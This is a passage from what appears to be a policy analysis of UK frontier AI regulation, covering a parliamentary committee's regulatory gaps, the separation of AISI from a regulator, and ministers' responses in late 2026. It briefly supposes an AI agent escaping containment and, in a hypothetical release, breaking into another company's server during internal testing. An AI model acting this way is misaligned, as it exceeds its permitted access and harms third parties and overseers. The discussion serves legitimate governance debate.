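| 3 | No independent verification of safety claims | Outsiders repeat some of the company's tests |
| 4 | Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | Rules apply while the company is still building the model and using it privately |
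| 5 | No safety evidence required before release | The company submits a reasoned safety case |
| 6 | No mandatory incident reporting | The company reports an agent's escape within a fixed time |
| 7 | No power to restrict or halt deployment | A regulator can order a company to withdraw a model |
| 8 | Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Stricter checks apply before anyone publishes a model's weights |
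| 9 | Inadequate liability and redress | Victims know whom they can sue |
| 10 | Weak protection for whistleblowers | Staff can report a danger even if nobody has broken the law |

Several of the gaps depend on one another. Incident reports are of limited use if nobody can act on them, and a company could challenge an order to withdraw a model without an agreed threshold for unacceptable risk. Giving officials access without a threshold would leave them where AISI is now, with measurements but no rule for acting on them.

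The committee thought Britain might need five approaches at once: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the people affected, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. No single approach would cover every risk. Criminal penalties, for example, might deter a fraudster but would not have prevented AISI's July incident.

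A general duty to prevent harm could cover dangers that nobody had foreseen when Parliament passed the law. British employers already have a similar duty to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, even from hazards that no regulation mentions. But nobody yet knows which precautions are adequate for a frontier model. A court might have to decide after an accident, which would be too late for the largest dangers. Targeted rules are clearer but go out of date more quickly, so the committee had good reason to want both.

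In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights had also called for new AI legislation, for a different reason. It thought legal responsibility for AI should lie with whoever is best able to prevent harm. Under that principle, developers would often be responsible for frontier models too, since a hospital using an OpenAI model cannot retrain it.

### A regulator separate from AISI

The Business Committee emphasised that AISI is not a regulator and must rely on voluntary cooperation. The committee wanted to protect AISI's research, so the new legal powers would need a separate regulator.

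There are good reasons to keep the two jobs apart. Engineers may speak more freely to a scientist than to an inspector who can fine their employer. If AISI had been the regulator when it had its own incident in July 2026, it would have had to investigate itself. In aviation, similarly, the Civil Aviation Authority makes and enforces safety rules while a different body investigates accidents.

The main drawback of a separate regulator is that few people understand frontier models well, and many of them work for the companies that build the models. A new regulator would compete with AISI for staff or depend on AISI's findings. If it depended on them, companies would soon realise that anything they told AISI could reach the regulator, and some of the benefit of keeping the two separate would disappear. Parliament could reduce this problem by requiring companies to disclose the most important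 facts to both.

The strength of the new powers would also depend on the kind of access they gave. Officials could use a model much as a customer does, test it with its safeguards switched off, or examine its weights. AISI needs more than a customer's access to learn what a model could do if someone got past its safeguards. Companies would reasonably worry about leaks, particularly of weights, so a law would have to say how officials must protect what they see.

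Powers over training would be harder to use. A British inspector could visit Google DeepMind's headquarters in London and question its researchers, but would have no right to enter a data centre in Texas. The government would have to require American companies to provide evidence about training as a condition of selling the finished model in Britain. It could enforce a decision about release more easily, at least for a closed model, because the developer can block British customers.

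### One release under both systems

Suppose an American company finishes training a closed model in March and plans to sell it worldwide from 1 June. In April, during an internal test, one of the model's agents breaks into another company's server. In May, experts could show that the model is very good at hacking and that a skilled person could bypass its safeguards in two days.

Under the voluntary system, the company decides whether to tell the British government about the break-in. It also decides whether AISI may test the model before June, for how long and with what access. Suppose it allows two weeks, and AISI finds the weakness in the safeguards and reports it. The company fixes part of the problem, judges that its own monitoring will catch most misuse, and releases the model on time.

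AISI may think this is a mistake. It can tell ministers, who can call the company, criticise it in public or warn hospitals to improve their defences, but ministers have no general power to delay the release. If the company had refused access, AISI would have started testing only on the release date, 1 June, when criminals could also buy a subscription.

Now suppose Parliament has closed the ten gaps. The company must report the April break-in, and the regulator asks how it has contained its agents since. In May the company submits its safety evidence, independent testers check it, and AISI runs its own tests. The government already requires the safeguards on models this good at hacking to withstand at least a week of expert attack. This model's safeguards lasted two days, so the regulator forbids its sale in Britain until the company has improved them.

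The company can then delay the release everywhere and fix the safeguards, in which case the British rule also makes people in other countries safer. Or it can release the model on 1 June everywhere except Britain. British hospitals could not then use it to find and repair weaknesses in their computers, while a criminal abroad could use it to attack them. Britain accounts for only about three per cent of the world economy, so many companies might choose to launch without it.

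Even then, the government would have learned of the break-in in April and the weak safeguards in May, early enough to warn the organisations most at risk. Under the voluntary system, it might have learned nothing until June. The right to information is therefore useful even when the power to stop a release fails, though a company with no business in Britain could ignore both.

If the company planned to publish the weights, the regulator would have to persuade it to wait, because no order or fine could recall the copies afterwards.

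### The four principles and the refusal to legislate alone

Burnham gave MPs four principles at the Liaison Committee on 30 November. Byrne's transcript and the version published by the Prime Minister's Office differ slightly in wording, but the substance is the same:

- People must keep control of AI, which means being able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers must be open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
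- Independent experts must be able to check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI should be a force for good, and bad actors should not have access to dangerous models.

He wants other countries to accept these principles in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

The second and third principles match the gaps the Business Committee identified in incident reporting and independent verification. Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the companies' laboratories, where they could watch a model during and after training. But he did not announce a law requiring any company to let them in. His office said he had asked the companies to be transparent and had offered them AISI's help with evaluation.

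The first principle is unclear about who may step in. If it means developers, they can already switch off their own closed models. If it means a government, that government would need something like the power to halt deployment, the lack of which was the committee's seventh gap. The fourth principle is hard to reconcile with highly capable open models, and Burnham did not say whether he wanted to restrict them.

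Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), told a conference in Doha on 5 December that developers should be required to have advanced AI models, including open ones, independently evaluated before release. She compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. The next day Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a British law requiring such testing.

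Reynolds told the BBC that it would be "counterproductive" to take a legal step that deprived Britain of access to frontier models. He said the best models appear first in the United States and later in China, so one country could not solve the problem by passing a law. Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, presented this as a rejection of any law to slow development, while Business Quarter presented it as a rejection of compulsory testing. These proposals are very different, because a limit on training would certainly slow a company, while a two-week test need not slow it much if the company fits the test into its normal schedule.

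Reynolds was right that Britain would lose something if companies launched models elsewhere but not in Britain, since its defenders need good models too. How much it would lose depends on how often this happened. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, which found that companies had delayed or withheld seven per cent of model releases in Britain relative to the United States. The figure was 11 per cent in the European Union, which has binding rules for general-purpose models.

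Those figures suggest that regulation can reduce a country's access to models, but 89 per cent of releases still reached the EU without delay. The difference between Britain and the EU is only four percentage points, and privacy law or commercial decisions may explain some of it. But the few models that companies held back may have been the most useful, and a British law would apply to a much smaller market than the EU's. The evidence is a stronger argument for designing a law carefully than for having none.

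Reynolds's argument is also in some tension with the government's amendment to the cyber bill. If Smith read it correctly, ministers were seeking a British power to make foreign developers test their models, which is the kind of step Reynolds thought might drive those developers away. Ministers could reply that a power limited to essential services is less likely to drive them away. The government has also not ruled out introducing protections before the international negotiations end.

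### Agreement, delivery and coincidence

Labour had already decided that the law should bind the most powerful developers when ministers formally agreed to this in the January 2025 response. The response therefore doesn't necessarily show that the committees influenced ministers, though it looks like their greatest success. Kyle had promised a statutory code in an interview almost four months before the Science Committee's final report, and the manifesto and the King's Speech followed. The Lords committee may have strengthened the case for legislation, but it published its report only two days before the interview, so Labour had probably settled its policy before the peers reported.

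By early December 2026, no government had delivered any of the laws on frontier developers that the committees requested. The cyber bill comes closest, since it would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and increase fines. However, the Starmer government announced the bill in July 2024, more than two years before the Business Committee's report. Its reporting duty would also fall on the organisations that suffer an attack, whereas the committee wanted AI developers to report what their models had done.

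The committee's influence on the October amendment is harder to judge. Ministers tabled it six days after the committee's first hearing, but they had announced their measures the day before that hearing, so they can't have been responding to what the witnesses said. They had known for weeks that the hearing was coming, and may have wanted measures to announce by then. If so, the committee affected only the timing of the policy.

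Byrne told Burnham that the four principles echoed his committee's report, published 12 days earlier. In Byrne's own transcript, however, Burnham said his intervention had come from AISI, from talks with the leading companies, including Anthropic, and from other leaders. Some people at the companies had told him governments needed to intervene. He had also promised in September, before the inquiry opened, to put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency.

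The similarity between the principles and the report is weak evidence of influence, because the ideas were not new. In 2023, Russell and McDermid had asked for checks before release, and Hogarth had complained that companies were evaluating their own models. Burnham and Byrne could easily have reached the same principles independently. But Burnham chose to announce them at a hearing with select committee chairs, and Byrne's questions gave MPs an early chance to ask whether the companies would comply.

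The government's formal response will be better evidence of whether the committee changed policy, because ministers must answer its recommendations. If they accept one they had not already adopted, such as a power to halt a model's deployment, the committee will have a much stronger claim to have influenced them. If they refuse, they will have to explain how Burnham's principles can work in Britain without it.
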